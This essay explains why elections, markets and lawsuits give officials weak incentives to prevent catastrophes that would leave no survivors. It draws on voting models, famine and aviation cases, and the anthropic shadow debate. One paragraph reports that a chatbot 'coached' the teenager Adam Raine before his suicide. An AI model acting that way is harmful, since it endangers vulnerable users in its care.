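# Why elections underweight risks that would leave no survivors

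## How do elections, markets and reputations learn from disasters?

Democratic accountability means that citizens can judge the people who govern them and remove them from office, most familiarly through elections. Courts, a free press and public inquiries supply much of the information that voters use. Customers, investors, insurers and litigants judge private firms. Nearly all of this judging takes place after something has gone wrong. When a bridge falls or a bank fails, the people harmed have a reason to complain and some evidence about who was careless. Policy then changes, often late and clumsily.

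An unsurvivable catastrophe is an event after which no electorate, market or public remains to judge those responsible. Human extinction is the clearest case. A survivable disaster is a harmful event, however large, after which enough people and institutions remain to assign blame and change policy. Officials and company directors take many precautions because they expect to be judged afterwards, and they lose that reason when a catastrophe would leave nobody to judge them. How serious this loss would be depends on how strongly the expectation of judgment influences precautions against survivable disasters.

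### From harm to correction

Retrospective voting means rewarding or punishing incumbents for what happened while they held office. The American political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1966 that this is reasonable, because voters who find an incumbent's performance poor have good grounds to try somebody else. Morris Fiorina added in 1981 that voters need little knowledge to do this. Most citizens cannot recite a government's policies, but, in a line of Fiorina's that Ang, Noble and Reeves quote in *Public Opinion and Public Support in Crisis Management* (2021), "They know what life has been like during the incumbent's administration." Ferejohn (1986) formalized the idea in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. Citizens in this model judge past performance instead of comparing rival candidates' platforms, as they did in earlier theory, and use the threat of defeat to get effort out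 of an official whose results also depend on luck.

Scholars disagree about why voters judge governments by past results. Some think voters are looking for competence and treat past results as a clue to future ones. Others think voters simply punish governments for bad times, without distinguishing harm the government caused from harm it could not control. Both explanations require an outcome that voters can observe and a later election in which they can respond to it.

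For elections, markets or reputations to correct a mistake, several things have to happen in order. First, a harm occurs and people notice it. They then blame someone, ideally whoever was responsible. Survivors or the bereaved organise, so that the grievance outlasts the news coverage. Finally, officials respond, or voters replace them with others who will.

Assigning blame is perhaps the step most likely to go wrong. Gasper and Reeves (2011) compared county-level results in American presidential and gubernatorial elections from 1970 to 2006 with records of severe weather. Voters punished presidents and governors for storm damage, which no politician causes, but they reacted far more strongly to how the politicians responded. When a president rejected a governor's request for federal assistance, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. In research on Hurricane Katrina reviewed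 by Ang and colleagues, voters who knew the job titles of particular politicians assigned blame correctly, while less informed voters fell back on party loyalty. Voters can evidently tell luck from conduct, at least when the conduct is as public as a refusal of aid. It is less clear whether they can do so for a precaution that someone took or skipped years earlier.

### Famine and the free press

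The best-known claim that accountability prevents mass death comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. His main contrast is between China and India. Nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, and the government left the policies behind it uncorrected for three years. No opposition parties in parliament could attack those policies, no free press could report their effects, and the government had no multiparty elections to fear. India's economy did worse in many ways. India had famines until the end of British rule, the last of them in 1943, but by Sen's account it had none after independence.

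He argues that famine mainly kills the destitute, and that a government can keep them alive by replacing their lost income, for example through public employment, so that they can buy food. This is cheap and easy enough that a government facing elections and hostile newspapers has a strong incentive to do it. India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, fed their people through severe natural disasters.

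Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenged Sen's rule that famines don't occur in functioning democracies, citing the Bihar famine of 1966–67, which struck an Indian state nearly two decades after independence. If Bihar was a real exception, the rule is not universal, but there is still a large difference between democratic India and a government that let a famine run for three years.

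The more important limit comes from the nature of famine, which Sen himself thought was in many ways the easiest case to analyse. Famines kill over months or years, so journalists can photograph the first victims while most of the people at risk are still alive. The public can then blame the government, and the government can change course, partway through the disaster. A government that foresees the photographs may act before anyone starves, but this depends on its belief that the newspapers will appear and the election will take place.

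### Sudden disasters and the people who will not let them go

Crashes and explosions prompt correction only after they happen. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied such sudden calamities as "focusing events", which make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for a solution. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they produce different kinds of politics. Legislation on cleaning up oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, and outrage at the highly visible damage ended the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised. A disaster puts an issue on the agenda most reliably when people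 can see the damage, and even then a new law may not be a good one. Birkland's later book *Lessons of Disaster*, which also covers the attacks of 11 September 2001, examines whether reorganising the bureaucracy after a disaster meaningfully changes policy.

Attention also fades, and often the bereaved keep it alive. On 12 February 2009 Continental Connection Flight 3407, a regional airliner flying from Newark to Buffalo, crashed into Clarence Center, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The victims' families formed a group to press for stronger pilot standards. Over the next 17 months they travelled to Washington more than thirty times at their own expense and testified before Congress. During the campaign, the National Transportation Safety Board held a public hearing in May 2009 and issued its final report on the crash in February 2010, according to the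 timeline in *Crash of Flight 3407*, on the families' memorial website. On 1 August 2010 President Obama signed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act. According to the summary in Frontline's *Airline Safety*, the act raised the minimum flight hours for airline pilots from 250 to 1,500 and directed the Federal Aviation Administration to bring in new rules on how long pilots may fly and stay on duty.

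A year after the law was signed, Gavett (2011), in *FAA Misses Deadline for Implementing Pilot Fatigue and Training Rules*, reported that the regulator was already behind the law's timetable. Still, AviationPros' *After 50 Died in Clarence, Flight 3407 Families Made Flying Safer* (2022) counts 1,186 deaths in crashes of American commercial planes in the two decades before Flight 3407, and two in the twelve years after the law. Such counts depend on a few large crashes, and the law was surely not the only change in aviation, so it cannot account for the whole difference. This period of few deaths ended in 2025, when a midair collision in Washington, D.C., killed 67 people, according to WSOC TV's *Lawmakers agree to aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026).

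The families kept defending the 1,500-hour rule after 2010. Some airlines blamed it for a shortage of pilots. One regional carrier asked the regulator to let it hire pilots with 750 hours, and another proposed reclassifying some flights as charters, which would have let it use co-pilots with as few as 190. In 2022 the families returned to Washington to argue against both requests. A rule that imposes ongoing costs needs people to defend it, and the relatives of the dead had the strongest motive to do so.

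Other campaigns have taken far longer. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool football supporters. The police blamed the crowd, and it took until 2012 for an independent inquiry to find that they had covered up their own mistakes. In July 2026, 37 years after the deaths, the House of Commons unanimously approved a legal duty of candour for public officials and sent the bill to the House of Lords (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Bereaved families had pressed the government to include the intelligence services. Blame was misdirected because the people who held the evidence had reason to hide it, and this could be corrected decades later because the families were still alive to insist on it.

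Artificial intelligence has already produced a similar case. Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after being "coached" by a chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). In September 2026 his mother, Maria, sat between two state legislators at an event for California's new child-safety laws, holding his photograph. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the bills Governor Gavin Newsom had signed include limits on chatbot sessions. Her presence does not establish how much one family influenced the legislature, but the political process needs grieving parents like her to learn from a disaster.

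### Prices, lawsuits and lost customers

Firms go through a similar sequence, with less need for anyone to organise. After a crash, some passengers book with another airline, relatives of the dead sue, and insurers raise the premium. Investors expect smaller profits and pay less for the shares. Thousands of people acting separately thus make carelessness expensive, and directors who can foresee the losses have a reason to spend on safety before any accident. Damage to the company's reputation adds to those losses, since even customers who never met a victim may avoid it.

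Elections, markets and reputations can respond to a disaster only through living people and working institutions. A damages claim requires a claimant and a court. A company loses a sale only when a customer can go elsewhere, and its share price matters only to buyers who expect a future.

### How much has to survive

The people who died on Flight 3407 could not complain about pilot training. Even in a small disaster, the dead need others to take up their cause, so correction depends on who and what remains. Disasters can be roughly ranked on that basis.

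| Step | Example | What happens to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Local accident | The crash of Flight 3407 | Every link can hold. Relatives and a largely unharmed public act for the dead. |
| Regional disaster | Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Victims may struggle to organise, but the rest of the country can investigate, pay and vote. |
| Global disaster with many survivors | A severe influenza pandemic or a world war | Blame scatters across borders, and no electorate can remove a foreign government. The other links hold, under strain. |
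| Collapse of the institutions of accountability | A nuclear war that leaves survivors in stone-age conditions | People notice the harm and may know whom to blame. They have no elections, courts or markets through which to act. |
| Extinction | A catastrophe that kills everyone | The harm occurs, and every later link is missing. |

Up to a point, a bigger disaster tends to bring more pressure for correction. Ang and colleagues cite research showing that more severe weather events get more media coverage and public attention. Hurricane Sandy caused an estimated $50 billion of damage a week before a presidential election, so voters were judging President Obama's handling of it almost at once. One study they describe estimates that the storm gained him about 4% of the vote in affected areas. Somewhere between a global disaster with many survivors and a general collapse, the relation reverses,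 because the harm keeps growing while people's ability to punish anyone for it falls to nothing. Officials who respond only to expected punishment would therefore take the most care over disasters of intermediate severity, and might take none over the worst.

Elections, markets and reputations give people in power a reason to prevent disasters largely because survivors can punish them afterwards. An unsurvivable catastrophe leaves nobody to do so. Left to themselves, these institutions will therefore tend to do too little to prevent one, compared with what they do to prevent disasters that people live through. Fear of punishment is only one of several motives for prevention, however. Officials generally want to stay alive, and voters can demand precautions against something that has never happened.

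The political point follows from a more general one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that human attitudes to danger developed through trial and error with hazards that recur. His examples include poisonous foods, Chernobyl and the world wars. With existential risks, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work, so people have to anticipate new threats and accept the sacrifices that early action requires.

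Bostrom's category of existential risk differs slightly from the one at issue here. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He would count a collapse from which humanity recovered after five hundred years as endurable, but the people responsible would still never face an election or lawsuit over it.

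### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Bostrom also suggested that people may not take existential risks seriously enough simply because they have never witnessed such a disaster. But people have also never witnessed many disasters that would leave plenty of survivors. Unsurvivable catastrophes usually have four properties that discourage precaution, and the absence of survivors is only one of them.

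Voters get little practice with rare disasters, so they learn from them slowly and unevenly. An official who ignores the risk of a flood that comes once in two centuries will probably leave office before it arrives. But rare disasters happen somewhere, and people in other places can still learn by studying them.

If a government neglects a problem that causes harm forty years later, the people harmed will be able to find out who was responsible, but by then the ministers may be dead. Blame then comes too late to deter the people who made the decision, although it can still change the policy.

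Successful prevention is invisible, and this is as true of common, immediate dangers as of remote ones. Nobody can identify the passengers who are alive because of the 1,500-hour rule, though anyone can point to a cancelled flight. Sen noticed the same thing about democracy, whose protective power people may hardly miss while all is going well.

A disaster with no survivors poses a different kind of problem, because it leaves no voters to judge the government. Suppose experts thought such a disaster likely within the present government's term, and a costly, highly visible programme could avert it. Rarity, delay and invisibility would hardly matter, but if ministers failed to act, there would still be no election at which to punish them.

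The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Showing that governments neglect an unsurvivable catastrophe does not show which of the four properties causes the neglect. Evidence that they neglect ordinary hazards is not much help either. A government that spends too little on earthquake-proofing its schools can expect to face angry parents after the next earthquake, so a lack of survivors does not explain its neglect.

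## Why does accountability fail when a disaster would leave no voters?

Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of an official who wants to win re-election and must decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster. The models cover hurricanes, floods and epidemics, which leave voters alive to hold the election. The officials still neglect prevention under a wide range of conditions, even when voters are perfectly rational. Much of the failure therefore has nothing to do with extinction, and measuring what the absence of survivors adds requires separating out that part first.

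### Effort goes where voters will notice it

Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, modelled a career-minded policymaker who could protect the public against a possible crisis. The public sees only how things turn out, not the policymaker's ability or actions. It uses the outcome to judge how able the policymaker probably is and to decide whether to keep them. The policymaker can put effort into protection or into activities that make people better off as long as no crisis comes. Protection would serve the public better when the crisis could be catastrophic, but the policymaker doesn't provide protection if such a crisis is also sufficiently rare.

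If a flood has a 1% chance of arriving in any term, then in 99 terms out of 100 the public judges officials on roads, schools and wages, and work on flood defences doesn't affect that judgment. Although the public could lose more in a larger flood, officials have hardly any more reason to prepare for it, because the worst voters can do is remove them from office, and they can already do that over a moderately bad flood.

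A competent official may also have reason to keep quiet about a danger. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) models an official who receives private advice on whether the chance of a disaster is high or low. A competent official receives correct advice, while an incompetent one receives advice that is uninformative. Voters hear what the official declares, see whether disasters occur during the term, and re-elect the official if they then think the official is more likely to be competent than a newcomer.

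Suppose the chance of a disaster is either 1% or 5% a year, a term lasts four years, and a competent official knows the true figure is 5%. There is still an 81% chance that nothing will happen before the election. In that case, voters will lean towards the lower figure and an official who warned of the higher one will look less competent, so the official is safer saying that the risk is low. Benoît and Dubra prove that when even the higher probability is small enough, honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. For a threat that either arrives during the term or does not, such as an outbreak of avian flu, honest reporting is not an equilibrium whenever the higher probability is below one half. If voters also assume that spending reflects what the official believes about the risk, the official spends as though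 the risk were low, and in the extreme case spends nothing, however much damage the disaster would do.

Benoît and Dubra give the example of New Orleans, where Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of the city in 2005. Engineers had known that the levees could not withstand a strong hurricane. But based on the historical record, the chance of a hurricane of the highest category was only 2.4% in four years and 4.7% in eight. Benoît and Dubra read the government's inaction as a rational bet that nothing would happen to shake the public's confidence, though it was a poor bet for the city given the damage at stake.

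### Rational voters who punish prevention

In Fox and Van Weelden's model, accountability fails partly because voters cannot see what the policymaker did. Showing them the spending might not fix this. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) asked why democracies struggle to pay now for protection against climate change and natural disasters. In their model, only politicians know their own motives. Voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

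An invented case shows how this can make sense. In a coastal town, most politicians are public-spirited, but a few profit from construction contracts. Voters cannot tell how high a sea wall the town needs. If they are suspicious of large projects, a public-spirited mayor will propose a modest wall to avoid looking corrupt. Only politicians who want the contracts will then propose large walls, so the suspicion is justified. Voters know that the modest wall is too low, but they gain nothing by voting the mayor out, because any honest challenger would build the same one.

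Good prevention can look bad afterwards even when private motives play no part. *A Model of Crisis Management* (Li and Zhou, 2020) describes a government that knows a threat is severe and a citizen who is unsure. Suppose the citizen thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is severe. If it is, strict measures will contain it 80% of the time and mild measures 20% of the time. If it is not, all will go well whatever the government does. The citizen thinks strict measures are justified if the chance of a severe threat is at least 47%, so she supports them. The government imposes them and nothing terrible happens. That is some evidence that the threat was never severe, so by the ordinary rules of probability her estimate drops to 44%. Because this is below 47%, she now thinks the government overreacted, even though she supported the measures at the time.

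Mild measures are also dangerous for the government. If they fail, the citizen learns that the threat was severe and blames the government for doing too little. Li and Zhou offer anecdotal evidence that the fear of looking foolish is well founded. President Gerald Ford was widely ridiculed for a heavily publicised 1976 campaign against a new influenza that proved less deadly than expected. Woodrow Wilson escaped such blame for his failures in the 1918 pandemic.

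### A worked example

Suppose an unsurvivable catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each term of office, and a prevention programme would cut that chance to 0.5%. The programme is expensive and annoys people, so it lowers the incumbent's chance of winning the next election, if there is one, from 60% to 58%.

An incumbent who adopts the programme has a 0.995 probability of reaching election day, and one who neglects the danger has a 0.990 probability. Being about 1.005 times as likely to reach election day is the careful incumbent's only electoral advantage. Multiplying each probability by the incumbent's chance of winning if the election is held gives the careful incumbent a 57.7% chance of another term and the careless one 59.4%. The programme would improve the chance of another term only if it reduced the chance of winning by less than about 0.3 points, and it reduces it by 2.

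Now suppose a disaster is just as likely but survivable. To keep the comparison simple, assume that preparation limits the damage without making the disaster less likely, and that it again lowers the incumbent's chance of re-election by 2 percentage points if nothing happens. After the disaster, voters re-elect prepared incumbents 70% of the time and unprepared ones 20% of the time. Voters severely punish failure to prepare, but the disaster happens only once in a hundred terms, so the incumbent's incentive to prepare is just half a point (1% of the 50-point difference).

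| Disaster with a 1% chance per term | Chance of another term with prevention | Chance of another term without it | Advantage of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsurvivable | 57.7% | 59.4% | 1.7 points |
| Survivable | 58.1% | 59.6% | 1.5 points |

A politician who cares only about re-election neglects both. Even if voters after the disaster re-elected every incumbent who had prepared and none who hadn't, the incentive would rise only to one point, which is still too little. The disaster's rarity weakens the incentive more than the lack of surviving voters does.

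Survivors affect a politician's incentives more when a disaster is more likely. Under the same assumptions, preparing for a survivable disaster becomes worthwhile for an ambitious politician once its chance exceeds about 3.8% a term, compared with about 6.5% for an unsurvivable one. Between those figures, the politician would prepare only for the disaster that voters survive.

### What the missing survivors take away

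The sums above cover a single term, so they omit the largest difference, which is that voters learn from disasters they survive. After a first flood, voters who used to resent paying for defences may demand them. The 2-point penalty can then shrink or become a bonus, giving every later incumbent better incentives than the one in office during the flood. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that shocks such as natural disasters should be expected to move votes even when nobody blames the government for them, because they let voters learn what their government is like. An unsurvivable catastrophe would provide as much information, but no voters would be left to use it.

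Countries also learn from one another. If a hundred countries each run an independent 1% risk of some disaster per term, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them suffers it. Li and Zhou include such lessons from abroad in their model. A government that prevented a disaster by acting strictly can silence its critics if a second country responds mildly to the same threat and suffers for it. No country could learn this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone, because none would survive it.

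In fact the absence of survivors removes half of Li and Zhou's dilemma, and it is the half that favours caution. Citizens who live to judge a government's mild measures will always have seen a good outcome. In the numerical example, their estimate that the threat was severe falls from 50% to 17%, and they approve of the government's restraint. Only the strict government still risks condemnation. (Whether people ought to take comfort from their own survival is a separate puzzle.)

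By the same reasoning, officials have even less incentive to warn of a disaster that would leave no voters than Benoît and Dubra's result suggests. In their model, an official who warns of a high risk needs a disaster to prove the warning right, so an honest warning can help the official politically when a disaster is more likely than not. But if the disaster would kill the electorate, voters can judge the warning only when the disaster hasn't happened. The official then looks less competent for having given it, even if the true probability was 90%.

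### Is it true that nobody would be left to punish?

A disaster that would leave no voters removes the electoral reward for preparing. In the worked example, a prepared incumbent has a 70% chance of re-election after a survivable disaster, and an unprepared one has a 20% chance. After an unsurvivable disaster, both chances are zero. People sometimes shorten the argument to the claim that politicians neglect extinction because nobody would be left to punish them. Taken literally, that claim is weak, because an incumbent who lets a catastrophe happen loses the next term just as surely if the voters are dead as if they are furious.

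The disaster would kill the politician too. Suppose an entirely selfish incumbent values staying alive as much as *L* further terms in office. Adopting the programme is then worth 0.995 × (*L* + 0.58), which is the chance of surviving multiplied by the sum of the value of being alive and the chance of another term. Not adopting it is worth 0.990 × (*L* + 0.60). The two are equal when *L* is about 3.4, so a politician who would rather stay alive than have four more terms should adopt the programme, and presumably most would.

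This protection weakens quickly as the risk gets smaller. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a term, and the programme again halves it, prevention is in the incumbent's interest only if they value staying alive more than about 39 further terms. At 0.01%, the figure is close to 400. With a 0.1% risk, the programme would spare the incumbent a 1-in-2,000 chance of death, and plenty of people accept chances like that for their work. An incumbent in their seventies already runs a far greater risk of dying within four years.

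A selfishly cautious incumbent also counts only their own life, although halving a 0.1% risk of extinction would save, on average, four million of the eight billion people alive. That calculation also assumes that the incumbent decides alone. One member of a legislature of 500 will rarely determine whether the programme passes, so their vote hardly affects their own safety, although voters can still hold them fully accountable for it.

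*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives the rate at which rational people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit because it comes later. For someone purely selfish, the risk of dying while others survive and the risk of dying along with everyone else add to this rate in the same way. Someone who cares about descendants can partly offset the first risk by having children, but not the second. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes everyone more impatient, and impatient people invest less in the future, including in avoiding extinction.

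That effect may be real, but another one opposes it. In the worked example, a larger risk makes prevention more attractive because a programme that halves the danger removes more of it. The paradox should be strongest where a precaution costs money now and brings benefits only decades later, and weakest where it reduces a risk that is already present. A selfish politician who believed in an imminent threat of extinction would have good reason to act, but less reason to act on a threat that looks small during any one term.

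### The tragedy of the uncommons

Small risks add up over many terms. The American judge Richard Posner made this central to the political part of his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes his phrase "foreshortened political horizons", which describes officials who look no further than their own time in office. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, used the New Orleans flood to show how the risk changes with the length of the horizon. The Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the flood's annual probability at 0.33%. This amounts to almost 10% over thirty years, which a city should take seriously, but only about 1.3% over one four-year term.

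Each government can thus reasonably bet that the disaster won't happen during its term, but if every government makes the same bet, one of them is nearly certain to lose. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, describes thermonuclear war as a catastrophe that is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done, yet that each successive government and generation may fail to address.

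The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener called the wider problem the "tragedy of the uncommons" in a review of Posner's book, published under *Book Reviews* (2005) in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. He contrasted it with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a pasture or a fishery each take too much and ruin it. Societies often escape that tragedy because fish become scarce, prices rise, and communities notice in time to agree on limits. The catastrophes that worried Posner, such as an asteroid strike or an engineered pathogen, may give no such warning.

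Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, developed the idea and identified several causes, two of them psychological. The first, which he calls the unavailability heuristic, is that people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an event that has never happened. The second is mass numbing, the failure of concern to keep pace with the number of possible victims. As a result, Wiener argues, experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, so politicians feel little pressure from voters to listen to the experts. This reverses the pattern often seen with dangers the public has experienced vividly, which worry the public more than experts.

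The psychological part is open to dispute. As Wiener noted in his 2005 review, Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others have found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones they dread. So people may not neglect a rare catastrophe if they can picture it and find it frightening.

Wiener's legal cause, underdeterrence, is better supported. It concerns the threat of having to pay damages, which Johnson illustrates with the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). The court held that a landowner who keeps something dangerous on his property does so "at his peril", since he must compensate the neighbours if it escapes. Johnson points out that where an accident could kill millions of people or wreck the planet, everyone shares the peril and no payment could shift it back to the person responsible. He considers it vanishingly unlikely that the prospect of such damages would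 influence anyone's conduct.

One of his cases is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that an American government laboratory started up in 2000. Critics had said it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would eventually destroy the Earth. One model in the laboratory's safety report put the chance at no more than 1 in 10,000, which the report described as a comfortable margin. A later version changed the limit to 1 in 100,000. These were upper limits, so the true chance may have been far smaller or zero. But a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to more than 700,000 expected deaths, and American regulators often step in when a private firm's activities create a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The federal statute on suing the government allows only compensation after the damage, and it exempts decisions of this kind.

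Most of the people with something to lose from extinction have no vote. When Posner estimated its cost, he counted the six billion people alive at the time and, arbitrarily, six billion more from all future generations. He valued each life at $50,000, far below the $7 million the American government was using for health regulations, to show that his case for prevention did not depend on generous assumptions. That put the cost at $600 trillion, so a programme that cut the risk by half a percentage point would be worth $3 trillion. If humanity would otherwise last for many more centuries, the number of future people could be many times larger, and the present electorate's share of the loss would be tiny.

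Today's voters may care about their grandchildren and vote accordingly, but nothing requires them to. Extinction would prevent future people from ever existing, so they could never complain, as the victims of other long-delayed harms can. Some philosophers deny that a person who never exists can lose anything. Anyone who agrees will count only the deaths of the living, which would still be the worst disaster in history.

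### Judging by outcomes and judging by actions

Defenders of democracy can reasonably reply to much of this that voters need not wait for the catastrophe. They can judge a government by the precautions it took, whatever happened afterwards, just as the police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone. On this view, accountability fails when voters judge by outcomes but not when they judge by actions, because they can do that while everyone is still alive. In the worked example, the problem would disappear if the incumbent gained 2 points from the programme instead of losing 2.

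This reply fits well with the theory of Fox and Van Weelden, who attribute their result to policymakers wanting to keep their jobs while the public can't see what they do. Opening the safety records to the public would therefore weaken one of those causes. Johnson proposes a legal counterpart, in which courts would hear challenges to dangerous government experiments before they take place. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for candidates who pursue prevention, which is some sign that the public is willing, though people may vote differently from how they answer surveys.

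However, voters can misjudge an incumbent even when they see what the incumbent does. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters see how much the incumbent spends but have to guess at the motive, and so they wrongly punish an incumbent who spends more.

*To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an election in which a competent incumbent knows the actual probability of a disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. Either can take a costly measure that is certain to prevent the disaster, but voters would want the measure only when the probability is above average. Voters later see whether the incumbent acted and whether the disaster struck. If the incumbent acted, they may or may not learn whether the disaster would otherwise have happened.

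Fishman and Klunover compare two kinds of voter. The first kind asks only whether the policy looks right on the evidence available by election day, and a competent incumbent who faces these voters uses what she knows. She acts when the probability of disaster is above one half if the truth always comes out, above one third if it comes out half the time, and on any risk at all if it never comes out. The second, more sophisticated kind also asks whether the choice suggests that the incumbent is competent. An incompetent incumbent has no special information, so she makes the same choice every time. If that choice is to act, acting becomes a sign of incompetence, and no incumbent who wants to win will do it. The only stable outcomes are that both types of incumbent always act or that both never do. The competent incumbent ignores her own knowledge, and the more sophisticated voters end up worse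 off than the first kind.

The result depends, among other things, on the assumption that voters have no independent way to learn the probability, which is often roughly true of an unprecedented danger. Voters can count inspectors and read budgets, but they cannot easily tell whether the spending suits the risk. A politician who wants credit for caution may therefore choose the most visible precaution over the most useful one. Some precautions do harm. Wiener gives the example of an attempt to deflect an asteroid that breaks it into several pieces, each still on course for the Earth. Experience eventually exposes useless precautions against ordinary hazards, but for an unsurvivable catastrophe voters would have to rely on advance estimates of the risk from people they have reason to trust.

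## What can we infer from never having suffered such a catastrophe?

Voters who have no advance estimate they trust may reason that a catastrophe is probably unlikely because it has never happened. This reasoning is sound for most dangers, but scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it works for a danger that would have left no survivors. In that case, the evidence may be distorted by a selection effect, which arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

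When a disaster would leave survivors, a record without one shows roughly how high the risk could be. If a country has run large dams for eighty years without a collapse, it can dismiss a 10% annual chance of a collapse, which would produce such a record only about once in 4,600 times. A 1% annual chance remains plausible, because it would produce such a record 45% of the time. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound at the annual risk that would have given the record only a 5% chance of occurring. Dividing three by the number of years roughly gives this 95% upper bound, which here is 3/80, or about 3.8% a year. The true risk could be far lower, and the calculation assumes that it stayed the same.

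### The anthropic shadow

People survive dam collapses and can record them, but nobody would be left to record an extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record can therefore make such catastrophes look less likely than they are. If 1,000 planets like the Earth each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given period, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone who could study it, about 500 planets would have an eruption and 450 of those would have no survivors. Inhabitants of the other 550 planets could examine the rocks, but only 50 of these planets, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

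If a catastrophe has probability P and kills all observers with probability Q, the share of surviving observers who find it in their past is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.9, this is about 9%. As Q approaches 1, the share falls to zero, whether the catastrophe is common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event would be sure to kill everyone, people cannot trust any estimate of its probability based on the historical record.

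The "shadow" is the part of history that no one could discover. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. Few known craters are both large and recent, as the theory predicts, but the same would be true if enormous asteroids were rare.

The theory challenges safety arguments that rest on the Earth's long survival. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues answered that this record should not reassure us, because if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be left to notice that the argument was wrong. They prefer evidence that does not depend on the Earth's own history. For example, astronomers can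 estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star by studying nearby stars, and can search directly for asteroids.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that the 5.5-fold correction leaves out half the evidence. The inhabitants of a surviving planet know how many eruptions their rocks record, but they also know that they have survived, which was much more likely if eruptions are rare. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that taking both facts into account brings the estimate back to the frequency in the rocks.

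Suppose people find evidence of one eruption in the last eleven periods, and each eruption had a 90% chance of ending all life. The chance of an eruption in each period could be 1 in 11, the rate in the rock record, or 1 in 2, the corrected estimate. Among planets where life survives, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues identified. But life has a 39% chance of surviving all eleven periods if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and only a 0.14% chance if it is 1 in 2, so survival favours the lower figure by about 280 to 1. Together, the two facts favour the lower figure by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio people would have reached if the eruptions had been harmless.

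Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have observed a fatal eruption there, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she can estimate the chance of an eruption from how often eruptions have occurred. An Earthling may know all the same facts about the Earth's history. He additionally knows only that he is the Earthling, and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

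The disagreement is sharpest for a catastrophe certain to kill everyone, because the only record anyone could observe is one of survival. Humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century if the annual risk were 1%, and a 99% chance if it were 0.01%. On Thomas's view, a century of survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 2.7 to 1, and someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 73% confident in the lower one. On the opposing view, people must take their own survival as given. They would have seen no such catastrophe at either level of risk, so they should stay at 50%.

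An online essay from 2022, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests the opposing view with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random without knowing which it is, pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. If surviving taught the player nothing, there would be no reason to prefer either gun for the second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about 1 chance in 1,000, because they must use the dangerous gun once. Survival is therefore evidence that the first gun is the safer one, and a reason to keep it.

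The wider dispute continues because philosophers have not agreed on a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. One proposed rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories that make one's existence more likely. It supports Thomas's conclusion here, but it also favours theories merely because they fill the universe with more people, which many find absurd. Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from a group of observers, so the answer can depend on the choice of group. *Against Anthropic Shadow* says that the anthropic shadow reappears if there are a great many inhabited planets and the group includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history, but it treats that choice of group as arbitrary.

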